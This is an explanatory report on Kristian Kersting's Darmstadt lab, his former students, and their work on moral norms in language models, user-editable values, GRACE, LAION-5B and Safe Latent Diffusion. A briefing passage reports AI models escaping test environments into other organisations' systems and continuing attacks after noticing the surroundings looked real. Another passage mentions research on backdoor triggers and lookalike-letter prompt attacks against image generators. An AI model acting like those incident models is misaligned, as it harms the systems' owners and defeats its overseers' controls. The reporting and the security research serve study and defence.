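# Kristian Kersting's doctoral students and postdocs, and the spread of Darmstadt's trustworthy-AI research

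## Who are these researchers, and where did they go?

Kristian Kersting heads the Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning lab at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany. A good part of the lab's work concerns whether people can trust what a neural network produces. Seven researchers who trained or worked with Kersting did much of it: Patrick Schramowski, Manuel Brack, Felix Friedrich, Wolfgang Stammer, Björn Deiseroth, Matej Zečević and Devendra Dhami. At least four of them have since left, for Adobe, Meta, a Max Planck institute and a Dutch university.

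Their work covers three topics. The first is the moral norms that language models pick up from text. The best-known result here is the "moral direction", a line in a model's embedding space along which actions range from "don't" to "do". The second is safe generation, which means keeping generative models from producing harmful or offensive output, with methods such as Safe Latent Diffusion for image models. The third is explanations that people can check and correct. It includes explanatory interactive learning (XIL), in which a person corrects a model's explanation as well as its answer, and the argument that language models are "causal parrots", which repeat causal claims without reasoning causally. "Darmstadt agenda" is shorthand for all this work, though the lab has no official programme of that name.

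Kersting came to these questions from logic and probability. According to his lab page, he took his doctorate in Freiburg in 2006, spent 2007 as a postdoc at MIT, and worked at the Fraunhofer research organisation, in Bonn and in Dortmund before moving to Darmstadt in 2017. His home field, statistical relational AI, joins logical rules with uncertain data. That helps explain the lab's lasting interest in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or logic.

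### Embeddings, activations and directions

All three lines depend on a few ideas about how a neural network stores what it has learned. A network works only with numbers, so a language model must first turn text into numbers. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a word, a sentence or an image. The list usually has hundreds or thousands of entries, and training tends to give items with related meanings similar lists. Each list can be read as the coordinates of a point, which would lie on a sheet of paper if the list had only two entries. Nobody can draw a space of a thousand dimensions, but distances and angles work the same way there.

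Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. The input passes through a stack of layers, and each layer combines the numbers it receives using weights fixed during training, so only the activations change from one input to the next. A sentence embedding is often just the activations of one late layer, averaged over the words.

A direction is an arrow in this space. One common way to find one is to average the embeddings of sentences that have some property, do the same for sentences that lack it, and subtract one average from the other. Another is to find the line along which a set of points spreads out most. A new sentence's position along the arrow is its score, e · v, where e is its embedding and v is the direction, scaled to length one. The score is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of e and v. If v = (0.6, 0.8), a sentence at (2, 1) scores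 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, and a sentence at (−2, −1) scores −2.0.

Researchers use directions to read a network, by computing the score, and to steer it, by adding a multiple of v to the activations midway through the computation so that the output shifts. A score alone proves little, because researchers can compute one for any direction, including one that has no effect on what the model writes.

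Kersting explained steering to journalists in plain terms at an online press briefing on 25 August 2026, recorded in a machine-made transcript, Science Media Center Germany's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026). He said that activations show how strongly each neuron is responding at a given moment. His group has tried to link them to logical knowledge, so that when a certain response goes up, the system turns it down. He was answering Jonas Geiping, who leads a safety research group in Tübingen and had just said that nobody can write rules into a neural network one for one. Kersting thought "can't be done" was too quick a conclusion, though he did not claim that rules always solve the problem.

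### The seven, and an eighth

Schramowski has stayed closest to Kersting. He finished his master's degree in Dortmund in 2017 and joined the Darmstadt lab that year, when Kersting also moved from Dortmund to Darmstadt. Schramowski lists 2017 to 2023 as his doctoral years. Since 2022 he has worked at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, where he now leads a research group in the department Kersting heads.

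Brack did all his degrees at Darmstadt and was a doctoral candidate from 2022 to 2025, though his page does not list the doctorate itself. He interned at Adobe in Seattle in 2023 and in San Jose in 2024, and the company hired him in 2025. He now describes himself as an applied research scientist at Adobe Firefly, the company's family of image generators. He keeps an adjunct post at hessian.AI, Hesse's centre for AI research, where he leads the work on large generative models.

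Friedrich was Kersting's doctoral student from 2021 to 2025 and has since been a postdoc in Montreal at FAIR, Meta's fundamental research group. His own publication list is the best evidence that the three lines of research never belonged to separate teams. He wrote with Stammer on correcting models that rely on shortcuts, with Brack on steering image generators, with Schramowski on screening image datasets, and with Deiseroth on making a model's internal features readable. His more recent work includes a 2026 paper on getting video generators to produce physically plausible video.

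Stammer also completed his doctorate under Kersting, with distinction. He is now a postdoc with Bernt Schiele at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, and his research subject has changed less than those of the others who moved. He says his central question is which building blocks are right for a given reasoning task. They might be concepts, objects, relations or small programs. He argues that models that reason by combining such blocks could be both powerful and interpretable, though many researchers assume that interpretability requires giving up some power.

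Dhami earned his PhD at the University of Texas at Dallas with a thesis on learning from noisy healthcare data. He came to Darmstadt as Kersting's postdoc in September 2020 and then led a hessian.AI group on causality and neuro-symbolic AI. He is now an assistant professor in the Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence group at TU Eindhoven. An alumni award from hessian.AI pays for trips back to Darmstadt, where he still advises doctoral students.

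There is less evidence about the other two. The lab's page for Zečević lists him as a doctoral candidate with Kersting from 2020 "to now", but the page is undated and six years is a long time for a doctorate, so it is weak evidence of where he works in late 2026 or whether he has finished. Deiseroth has worked with both the lab and Aleph Alpha, a language-model company in Heidelberg. Two of his 2024 papers, with Schramowski and Kersting among the co-authors, deal with language models that need no fixed vocabulary and with the damage that compression does to a model. Aleph Alpha presents both methods as highlights of its own research. In 2026 he was the last-named author of a paper on the company's German training data, which suggests he still works with Aleph Alpha, but his exact post and the status of his doctorate are unconfirmed.

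An eighth Darmstadt researcher, Lukas Struppek, is the only one of the group known to have joined an organisation devoted entirely to AI safety. Struppek published a doctoral thesis on security, privacy and ethical risks in generative AI in June 2025, and that November joined FAR.AI, a non-profit safety research organisation, to study how robust and safe the most advanced language models are. Struppek's earlier papers are mostly about attacking systems to find their weaknesses. One describes planting hidden triggers in the text component of an image generator. Another, written with Friedrich, Brack, Schramowski and Kersting, describes exploiting the cultural biases of image models by replacing letters in the prompt with lookalikes from other scripts.

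### The institutions that link them

The group stayed connected after its members stopped being students in large part because of DFKI and hessian.AI. Kersting has headed DFKI's research department on the Foundations of Systems AI since 2022. Schramowski and Brack both took jobs there while they were still doctoral students, and Struppek was a senior research scientist at DFKI too. Kersting has also been founding co-director of hessian.AI since 2020. The centre gave Dhami his own research group, and Brack, who is in California, keeps a formal tie to Darmstadt through it.

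LAION, a German non-profit outside this group, releases open datasets for training image models. One of them, LAION-5B, contains billions of links to captioned images. Schramowski listed a LAION affiliation on a 2022 paper, so at least one member of the group had a formal connection to the organization supplying the data whose dangers the group was studying.

Brack helped start another open project, the research collective Occiglot, in early 2024. His co-founders came from DFKI, hessian.AI and Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web. The collective gathers and cleans data in languages other than English, then trains and tests open models on it. In an older copy of his lab page, Brack listed its aims as linguistic diversity and "cultural richness". In the newer copy, he adds that its name and branding are not yet settled.

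The closest commercial tie is to Aleph Alpha. *Lab 1141 for safe and transparent GenAI* (Hütig, August 2024) announced a joint laboratory between the university and the company's research arm. Aleph Alpha agreed to pay for new doctoral posts at the university through fellowships. In its own announcement, the company also offered industrial PhD positions inside the team and the use of its data and computing power. Friedrich co-led the lab from 2024 until he left for Meta.

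Kersting is also an investor in Aleph Alpha, which funds doctoral posts at his university and publishes with his students. He discloses the investment on his lab page but not its size. The stake is relevant when a joint paper reports that an Aleph Alpha method works well, though it is no reason to dismiss such papers. At the August briefing, he argued at some length that Europe should build its own models but did not bring up Aleph Alpha, and the moderator did not mention his stake when she introduced him.

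In April 2026 Aleph Alpha announced a merger with Cohere, a Canadian firm that sells language models to businesses and governments. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* reported that Cohere's shareholders were planned to own about 90% of the merged company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%, and described the deal as effectively an acquisition. Schwarz Group, the retailer behind Lidl and Kaufland, was a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had committed $600 million in future financing to the partnership. On 16 September Cohere announced a definitive agreement, still subject to final regulatory approvals, under which the Heidelberg office would remain as a research centre.

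In early October, Aleph Alpha was still releasing a model, Kolibri, under its own name, according to dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026). A news-agency report of 29 October, Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert groß in KI-Start-up Cohere*, treated the takeover as done but did not mention whether the approvals had come through. So Cohere probably controls Aleph Alpha by now, or soon will. It is unclear how this will affect Lab 1141.

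### What they have said about AI risk

Kersting's remarks on loss of control were the closest he came to discussing human extinction at the August briefing. Nobody asked about extinction, and he did not raise it. The three panellists were discussing recent cases in which AI models had got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. Kersting objected to the term "break out" because it suggests that the systems know they are locked in. When Geiping spoke of what the models were motivated to do, Kersting interrupted to say that models have no motivation, because motivation implies self-interest and some kind of self-awareness, and "we are not there yet". He compared the incidents to a crash test in which a car goes through the wall and hits a spectator, after which people would ask about the safety precautions rather than marvel at how capable the car was.

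Geiping replied that the word hardly matters, because a model with a task to solve can adopt intermediate goals, such as getting onto the internet, whether or not anyone calls that motivation. He had already described logs from the British government's AI safety institute in which a model noted that its surroundings looked like the real internet and continued its attack because success would earn points. This is a serious problem for the crash-test comparison, since a model, unlike a car, can assess whether its surroundings are real.

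Kersting also said that Anthropic had turned down its safeguards and told its models to try to get out. Anthropic gave a different account the following month in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), writing that it had told the models they were in a simulation and that a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Precautions did fail, as Kersting said, but Anthropic also judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

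He does not dismiss risk in general. He told the journalists that language models can do considerable good and harm, often through the same ability, and that the danger grows when people drop out of the control loop. He wanted "neither euphoria nor alarmism". He also argued that knowledge is not yet action, since a model can explain how to bake a pizza but has no oven. Regulators, he said, can use that gap by deciding where to deploy a system and what to connect it to. His firmest proposal was a German AI safety institute, modelled on the British one, to test models independently, and he complained most strongly that Germany talks about risks too much and builds too little. Given these views, he would probably be sceptical of extinction warnings, but this is an inference, as the briefing does not include his opinion of them.

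The research statements of Kersting's former students and colleagues deal with harms more immediate than extinction. Schramowski writes about biased decisions and other unintended consequences as AI automates more of life. Friedrich, who lists AI safety and alignment among his topics, wants to keep widely used image and video models from producing "harmful or biased outputs". Stammer's stated aim is models that people can understand and control. None of the three mentions extinction, but these are short professional summaries and may leave out much of what they think.

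## Do language models carry moral norms, and what became of that finding?

Language models pick up moral norms from text, at least in the sense that researchers can extract a rough scale of approval from the models' embeddings. For simple actions, the scale matches people's judgments fairly well. It is less clear whether it measures morality or mostly pleasantness. Several of the researchers who found it have since worked on systems in which people supply the values.

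### From yes-or-no answers to a direction

The work began with a way of questioning a model that cannot hold a conversation. Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, embedded a question such as "Should I murder people?" together with the answers "Yes, I should" and "No, I should not", and checked which answer lay closer to the question. The score is

cos(yes, question) − cos(no, question)

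where cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which equals 1 when they point the same way. Each verb's score was the average over ten phrasings, such as "Is it okay to …?" and "Is it polite to …?". "Smile" came out high and "harm" came out low.

The main correlation they reported, 0.73, compares the scores with a second machine-made measure, not with human judgments. That measure is how close each verb lies to lists of pleasant and unpleasant words in a different embedding. The researchers had also used it to pick the verbs, and their picks matched a standard sentiment lexicon, so "brunch" counted as a Do and "rot" as a Don't. This problem affects the whole line of work, since a scale running from pleasant to unpleasant would produce many of the same results as a moral one.

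*The Moral Choice Machine* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2020), a journal version, moved from single verbs to phrases. "Kill time" scored above "kill people", but "torture prisoners" landed among the Do's, and both "eat meat" and "be vegetarian" got negative scores. *BERT has a Moral Compass* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2019) had already switched to BERT, a newer language model from Google, and reported that better language models also gave more accurate moral scores.

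The next version, and the best known, was *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2022. The researchers dropped the answers and looked for a single direction in the embeddings. They used 64 verbs, ranging from "hug" and "thank" through "eat" and "travel" to "torture" and "murder". They put each verb into the ten questions, embedded the questions with a version of BERT adapted to whole sentences, and averaged the results to get one point per verb. Then they ran principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way to find the line of greatest spread. Because the questions differed only in the verb, they expected the points to differ most in how acceptable the actions were.

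A toy example with two-number embeddings shows the arithmetic. Suppose "help" sits at (4, 3), "murder" at (−4, −3), "travel" at (−0.6, 0.8) and "eat" at (0.6, −0.8). The points spread out most along the direction m = (0.8, 0.6), which accounts for about 96% of their variance. Along m, "help" scores 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5, "murder" scores −5, and the other two score 0. A new phrase, "tell a lie", at (−3, −1), scores −2.4 − 0.6 = −3. Dividing each score by 5, the largest absolute score, puts them all between −1 and 1 and gives "tell a lie" a score of −0.6.

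PCA itself does not know which end of the line is the good one. People have to read that off from the verbs.

### How well the scores match people

To check the direction, Schramowski and colleagues asked 29 students in Darmstadt to answer moral questions with yes or no, then asked 234 people online the same questions. They rescaled the answers so that 1 means everyone said yes and −1 means everyone said no. The scores below are from their study.

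| Action | Model | Students | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Across all the questions, the model's scores correlated with the students' answers at 0.78 and with the online answers at 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is strong for a method that used no human ratings. The gap between the scores for killing time and killing people shows that the score depends on more than the verb. Still, the model's score for eating meat was far from the human answers, and it rated helping old people as barely better than neutral.

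In a harder test, the researchers used 966 pairs of sentences in which a small change alters the morality, such as shooting a gun at a paper target versus at a person. Using the direction, they picked the better sentence 84.16% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The same paper also gives reason for caution, because the main axis explains only 25.64% of the variance among the verbs. The paper calls this "the majority", but it is only the largest share of any axis. It argues that this axis still carries the moral information because the next two axes have almost no correlation with the human answers (0.03 and −0.01).

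When they replaced their 64 verbs with verbs drawn at random from the thousand most common in English, two of the random sets gave moderate correlations with the human answers, 0.64 and 0.60, and a third gave −0.01. When they instead chose a fresh set of clear Do's and Don'ts, the resulting direction correlated with the original at 0.92. So the direction is stable, but it is not the main way in which verbs in general differ. Finding it requires starting with verbs that people already regard as good or bad, which is a form of human supervision even though nobody labels the verbs during the calculation.

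Nearly every question in the user study also uses one of the 64 verbs that define the axis. This overlap probably inflates the correlations, but they still have some value because the phrases in the questions add context that the calculation did not include.

### Using the direction as a filter

The researchers then used the direction to filter the output of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that writes one word at a time from a shortlist of likely next words. The filter scored the text so far with each candidate word added and removed candidates that brought the score below a threshold, but always kept at least five. The researchers tested it on prompts that tend to produce toxic text, generating ten continuations per prompt and counting how often at least one was toxic.

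GPT-2 alone had a probability of 0.87. With the filter at its strictest threshold, 0.5, this fell to 0.29. A fairer baseline is 0.71, which the unfiltered model scored after the researchers lengthened its shortlist to give the filter more words to choose from. Two established methods scored 0.49 and 0.58, both worse than the filter. An automated tool rated the toxicity, and Schramowski and colleagues doubted that it was free of bias.

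This is good evidence that the direction is useful, but it is not evidence that language models act on moral norms when they write, because BERT judged the text that GPT-2 wrote and the filter did not change GPT-2's internal workings. Safe Latent Diffusion, a later method from the group for image generators, comes closer to using a model's own knowledge to reduce its harmful output.

The authors wrote that they did not aim to show that language models "understand" morality, and that such models "should not be used to give actual advice". They also noted that BERT learned from English books and the English Wikipedia, so its scores may mostly reflect the English-speaking world of this century.

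### Do the norms change with the language?

That last caveat raised the question of whether a model trained on text in many languages carries the norms of each or applies English norms everywhere. An early test, *Do Multilingual Language Models Capture Differing Moral Norms?* (2022), found that XLM-R, which was trained on text in 100 languages, could match human answers even better than a single-language BERT.

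Hämmerl, Deiseroth, Schramowski, Kersting and colleagues (2022) carried out the fuller study, *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*. They translated the verbs and questions into Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese and computed a moral direction for each of these languages and for English. In XLM-R, the correlation with the earlier online study ranged from 0.74 in Czech to 0.86 in English and Chinese.

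The researchers got these high correlations only after giving XLM-R extra training on pairs of sentences, so that its embeddings would represent the meaning of a whole sentence. When they averaged the word embeddings of the original XLM-R, the correlations ranged from −0.30 to 0.10. The 2022 result for BERT also relied on a version trained to represent whole sentences. The extra training may have brought out norms that were already in the model, or it may have added something, and these experiments cannot show which.

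The human data were also limited, because every language was checked against the same online participants, most of whom lived in Brazil, India, Britain or the United States. A high correlation in Arabic therefore shows that the Arabic scores agree with that group, but not necessarily with Arabic speakers.

Hämmerl and colleagues next compared scores for film subtitles, where the same line exists in two languages and should score about the same in both. They read the 500 pairs with the largest gaps in each comparison and found mostly mistakes rather than cultural differences. XLM-R scored "Pure poison" at −0.69 and the German equivalent, "Pures Gift", at 0.65, probably because "Gift", German for poison, looks like the English word for a present. "I'll strangle you!" scored −0.62 in English and 0.90 in German, for no reason the researchers could find. "Traitors like you!" scored 0.72 in English,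 most likely because "like you" sounds friendly. These errors are consistent with the suspicion that the scale responds to the tone of individual words at least as much as to the action described.

Finally, the researchers gave the models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a survey that psychologists use to measure how much weight people give to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They had to reword many items first because the models handled negation badly. None of the models reproduced the average pattern of answers from any of the countries compared, and the differences between languages did not follow the differences between countries. The human samples were also skewed towards educated and left-wing respondents. Still, the conclusion seems right that the models vary by language, but in ways that are a poor guide to what speakers of those languages believe.

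Other groups have kept working on this question. *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (2023) builds on the Darmstadt finding that English models can tell right from wrong actions, and uses the same type of sentence model to score moral norms country by country. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) found that models' scores on the moral foundations differ significantly between English and other languages, and concluded that the models adapt to each language instead of imposing English norms. The claim that they don't impose English norms is better supported than the claim that they adapt to each language. A model can give different answers in Hindi and English without either answer matching the views of the people who speak the language, as Hämmerl and colleagues had already seen.

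A larger study supports the more cautious reading. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) covered 13 open-weight models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models' moral judgments differed substantially between languages, while their reasoning was much more alike and only partly matched the norms of human communities. The study also traced answers back to training text and found little word-for-word copying, so the models were not simply repeating one set of passages in translation. It takes up the Darmstadt question by examining what models write rather than directions in their embeddings, and whether it drew directly on the earlier work is unconfirmed.

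### The case against learning ethics from text

The sharpest published criticism of this kind of research concerns Delphi, a model that a different group released in 2021. Its developers trained it on 1.7 million moral judgments from crowdworkers to answer moral questions directly. As Hämmerl and colleagues report, Talat and colleagues objected that a model that produces moral judgments "cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms", and pointed out that Delphi's training data sometimes confused moral questions with medical advice or plain sentiment. Fraser and colleagues later found that Delphi gave inconsistent answers, including on the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several.

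The Darmstadt researchers have a partial defence, because they defined morality descriptively, as the norms a society holds, and said they were measuring what a model had absorbed, not teaching it what is right. Hämmerl and colleagues went further and wrote that language models "should not decide moral questions in the real world". They warned that such models may reinforce questionable beliefs or invent new ones, and that people might draw stereotyped conclusions about other cultures from the scores. They also conceded that a single axis oversimplifies morality.

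This works for the measurements but not for the filter. Using a moral score to decide which words GPT-2 may write enforces norms, which is what Talat and colleagues were worried about. The researchers intended their mildest threshold, −0.5, to catch topics such as murder and rape. Yet "eating meat" scores −0.6, so the filter would probably steer GPT-2 away from that too, although the online participants mostly approved of it. No one chose that rule. It came from BERT's training text, which is a large part of the case for letting people write the rules themselves.

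### Letting users amend the values

Friedrich and Stammer took a step in that direction with Schramowski and Kersting in *Revision Transformers* (2022). They observed that moral values differ between people and change over time, while retraining a large model is too expensive for almost everyone. They therefore left the model unchanged and kept the corrections in a separate list that a user can edit.

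Suppose a user asks, "Should I travel by plane?" The system embeds the question and compares it with every entry in the list. If the closest entry is similar enough, such as "Traveling by plane is bad for the environment," the system puts it in front of the question in the model's input. Otherwise, the system reports that it found no relevant entry and prompts the user to add one. The user can also change or delete entries at any time. This is related to explanatory interactive learning, except that people correct the model's input instead of its explanations.

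The researchers tested this on the collection of moral judgments used to train Delphi. T0, a language model with no special moral training, agreed with the collection 63% of the time. With 398,468 entries in the list, agreement rose to 86%. A selection of 29,825 entries did equally well. Adding about 3,000 more for questions that had no match raised agreement to 91%.

The researchers simulated user feedback rather than collecting it from real users. They chose entries from the dataset according to how well they helped the model on a separate portion of it. This makes the test easier than real use, because the entries and the test questions come from the same source and are often similar. Friedrich and colleagues found that the system did better the more closely an entry resembled the question. The experiment therefore shows that a model will follow a relevant correction when it gets one.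 It shows much less about the question that matters more to ordinary users, which is whether a person could write a few dozen corrections and end up with a model that shares their values in new situations.

The system does not use the moral direction, which appears only as background to explain why T0 does as well as it does before anyone corrects it. Letting anyone edit the values is also dangerous, because malicious users can edit them too. The researchers acknowledged this and suggested preventing users from editing some values, but they did not say who should choose which ones.

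### GRACE and explicit moral reasons

Schramowski's most recent work on the subject, done at DFKI, moves further from learned norms. He is fourth of five authors on *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026), which argues that AI systems should not mix moral considerations and practical goals in a single neural network, because nobody can then see why the system acted or challenge its reasons. Citing Delphi's systematic biases, the paper concludes that learning from data alone is not enough for robust moral reasoning. It does not use the moral direction. The proposal is less of a break from the earlier work than it looks, because the 2022 paper had already suggested combining language models with formal moral reasoning.

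GRACE puts the moral reasoning in a separate module made of explicit rules. Each rule has the form P(X) → φ(X), meaning that a fact P about X is a reason to take an action of type φ. A ranking determines which reason takes priority when two conflict. A "moral adviser" corrects the rules case by case, giving a reason each time. The adviser might be one person, an expert committee, or an agreed body of norms such as a publicly drafted constitution.

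The paper illustrates this with an imaginary AI therapist. It begins with a privacy rule (protect sensitive information) and a higher-ranking wishes rule (do what the patient asks). A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is sensitive information, so the privacy rule applies, and the therapist does nothing. The adviser objects that the therapist should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The module then adds a harm rule (report foreseeable harm) and ranks it above privacy.

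Next, the patient sends the same message but adds a plea not to intervene. The harm rule now favours reporting and the wishes rule favours not intervening, and nobody has ranked one above the other. The module therefore permits both and leaves the choice to the underlying AI agent, which can estimate how serious the risk is.

The most important decision in the example goes back to the opaque neural network that the rules were supposed to constrain. Jahn and colleagues present this as a useful division of labour, and in minor cases it may be. The adviser could add the missing ranking afterwards, but that might be too late for this patient. A cautious designer would presumably want a default for unranked conflicts, at least where someone's life is at stake.

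GRACE clearly makes a system's norms easier to challenge. Someone who disagrees with its privacy rule can find the rule, see what it outranks, and ask the adviser to change it. With BERT, a person who objects to the score for eating meat can point only to 64 verbs and a great deal of text. The objection from Talat and colleagues still applies to GRACE, because the adviser sets norms for everyone who uses the system, but it is at least possible to see who the adviser is.

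So far this is mostly a design. The paper reports no experiments, though it mentions two small proof-of-concept systems, one built on a language model. The team is working on a full open-source version and plans to measure how much the moral rules reduce performance and how well the system takes advice from real human overseers.

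## How did they try to make generative models safe, and how well did it work?

The Darmstadt researchers mostly tried to control image models after training, either by steering a model while it generates an image or by having a second model check the finished image. At its strongest setting, steering cut the share of inappropriate images on their own benchmark from 39% to 9%. The checking model reached about 91% accuracy on their own test images. Neither method repairs the training data, where the most serious problem was found.

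### The training data

Schramowski co-wrote *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont et al., 2022) with fifteen others. The paper introduced a dataset of the same name, which was used to train Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator. The team collected images with text descriptions from web pages archived by Common Crawl. They then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that embeds images and text in the same space, to drop pairs in which the two did not match. This cut about 50 billion candidates to 5.85 billion.

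They tried to filter out illegal images but kept and tagged offensive ones, so that users could decide what to exclude and researchers could study the rest. They recommended the dataset for academic research only. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained on it without excluding the tagged images and released the model to the public.

One classifier tagged pornography, and the other, Q16, tagged violence, degradation and other disturbing content. Q16 applies the idea behind the moral direction to images. In *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022), Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting started with 2,941 photographs that 2,716 people had rated from immoral to moral. They left CLIP unchanged and learned text embeddings that best separated the photographs rated immoral from those rated moral. Q16 labels a new image by which of these embeddings it is closer to.

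The best version was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 78% to 85% for older image networks. However, the researchers used only the 962 clearly bad and 712 clearly good photographs. They left out the 43% in the middle, which would be the hardest to classify. The raters were in the United States, so the tags reflect American judgments.

### What the filters missed

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. He found 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). The researchers mainly compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse material, as Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained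 on Child Abuse* explains, and did not look at the images themselves.

LAION (2023) took its datasets down on 19 December. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist only a day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. Thiel told Fortune (2023) that the dataset seemed to be the work of AI enthusiasts with little experience of safety measures.

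A cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) compared its links and images with about 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead. It calls this number an upper bound, but the method can find only material those organisations already know about.

LAION also found that the overwhelming majority of the matches scored above 0.99 out of 1 on the dataset's own pornography detector. So the tagging had worked fairly well, and much of the harm came from the decision to keep tagged images. If LAION had removed the highest-scoring images in 2022, it would probably have removed most of the known abuse material too. Re-LAION does roughly this. Its less strict version drops images that score above 0.95 and also have suspicious text, which removes about 1% of the dataset.

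Cleaning the dataset does not change models already trained on it. The Stanford report recommended withdrawing such models where feasible. Runway, a company that had worked on Stable Diffusion, later removed version 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

### How Safe Latent Diffusion works

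Before the Stanford finding, the group had argued that there was a reason to leave offensive images in the data, since a model that has learned what violence looks like can use that knowledge to avoid it. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, including Deiseroth and Kersting, built their method, SLD, on this idea in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023). SLD needs no further training.

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, usually over about 50 steps. It works on a compressed version of the picture. At each step, Stable Diffusion normally estimates the noise twice, once without any prompt and once with the user's prompt. It then exaggerates the difference between the two estimates so that the picture follows the prompt more closely.

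SLD adds a third estimate, based on a written list of unsafe concepts. The default list has twenty entries, including "hate", "nudity", "weapons" and "cruelty", and anyone running the model can edit it. For each number in the picture, call the three estimates u (no prompt), p (the user's prompt) and s (unsafe concepts). SLD computes

final estimate = u + g × (p − u − γ), where γ = w × (s − u)

Here g is the strength with which the model follows the prompt, and γ is the safety correction. Without γ, this is the formula that Stable Diffusion uses anyway. The weight w determines how much of the correction to apply:

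w = min(1, k × |p − s|) if p − s is below a threshold λ, and w = 0 otherwise

The number k sets how quickly the weight rises to its maximum of 1.

Suppose u = 0.10, p = 0.30, s = 0.40 and g = 7.5, with SLD's "strong" setting of k = 2000 and λ = 0.025. Without SLD, the final estimate is 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.20 = 1.60. With SLD, p − s is −0.10, which is below the threshold λ. The weight would be 2000 × 0.10 = 200, but it is capped at 1, so γ = 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. The final estimate becomes 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.20 − 0.30) = −0.65, which is below u instead of above it. If s were 0.05, p − s would be 0.25, above the threshold, and the estimate would stay at 1.60.

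The paper has "max" where the formula above has "min", in both the equation and the pseudo-code, which must be a mistake. With "max", the weight in the example would be 200 and the final estimate about −448, but the paper describes clipping the weight to avoid spoiling the image. The code in MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, a version of SLD for another software framework, caps the weight at 1.

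The researchers meant the threshold to identify where the prompt pulls the picture towards something unsafe, but the test is rough because it depends on the sign of the difference. With u = 0.10, p = −0.10 and s = −0.20, the prompt also pulls in the unsafe direction, but p − s is 0.10, so SLD does nothing.

SLD makes no corrections during the first few steps, called the warm-up, so that the overall composition can form. It also keeps a running average of past corrections, called momentum, and adds part of it to the current correction. At the strong setting, the average keeps 70% of its old value and takes 30% from the newest correction, and SLD adds half of the result at the next step. Momentum builds up even during the warm-up, so parts of the picture that keep drifting towards unsafe content get a stronger correction once SLD starts to act.

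### How well it worked

To test SLD, the researchers built a benchmark called I2P (inappropriate image prompts). They gathered 4,703 different prompts by searching for 26 terms, such as "bullying" and "vandalism", on Lexica, a site that collects prompts and images from Stable Diffusion users. Only 1.5% of the prompts were toxic by an automated measure, so blocking bad words would have caught very few of them. The researchers generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted an image as inappropriate if either Q16 or a nudity detector flagged it.

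| Method | Warm-up steps | Threshold | All prompts | Sexual | Violence | Shocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | – | 39% | 35% | 43% | 52% |
| Negative prompt | – | – | 18% | 12% | 24% | 28% |
| SLD weak | 15 | 0.0 | 29% | 23% | 36% | 41% |
| SLD medium | 10 | 0.01 | 19% | 14% | 23% | 30% |
| SLD strong | 7 | 0.025 | 13% | 9% | 17% | 20% |
| SLD maximum | 0 | 1.0 | 9% | 6% | 14% | 13% |

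The second row shows negative prompting, a simpler, existing method in which the list of unsafe concepts replaces the empty prompt. It did better than SLD's weak setting and about as well as the medium one. Only SLD's two stronger settings beat it, so Schramowski and colleagues' own results only partly support their claim that negative prompting works less well than SLD. SLD also changes the picture less. Its medium setting might put a nude figure in a bikini, for example, whereas a negative prompt tends to produce a different image altogether.

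These figures are approximate. Q16 flags many harmless images, and the researchers estimated its false alarm rate at roughly 9%, about the share of images still flagged at the maximum setting. The true share of inappropriate images could therefore be close to zero, but confirming this would require inspecting the images. The nudity detector may also have missed some inappropriate images, because it counted only exposed genitals. The 39% figure is much higher than an ordinary user would see, because the researchers chose prompts linked to unpleasant images.

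A user who tries many prompts still has a fair chance of getting a bad batch of images. The researchers estimated that if someone tried 25 of the prompts without protection, 96% of the images in the worst batch would be inappropriate. With protection at its maximum setting, the figure was still 60%, although false alarms inflate it.

SLD seems to reduce image quality only slightly. Paid online raters found the SLD image equal to or better than the original in about 63% of judgments and preferred the original in the other 37%. A standard automated quality score got somewhat worse.

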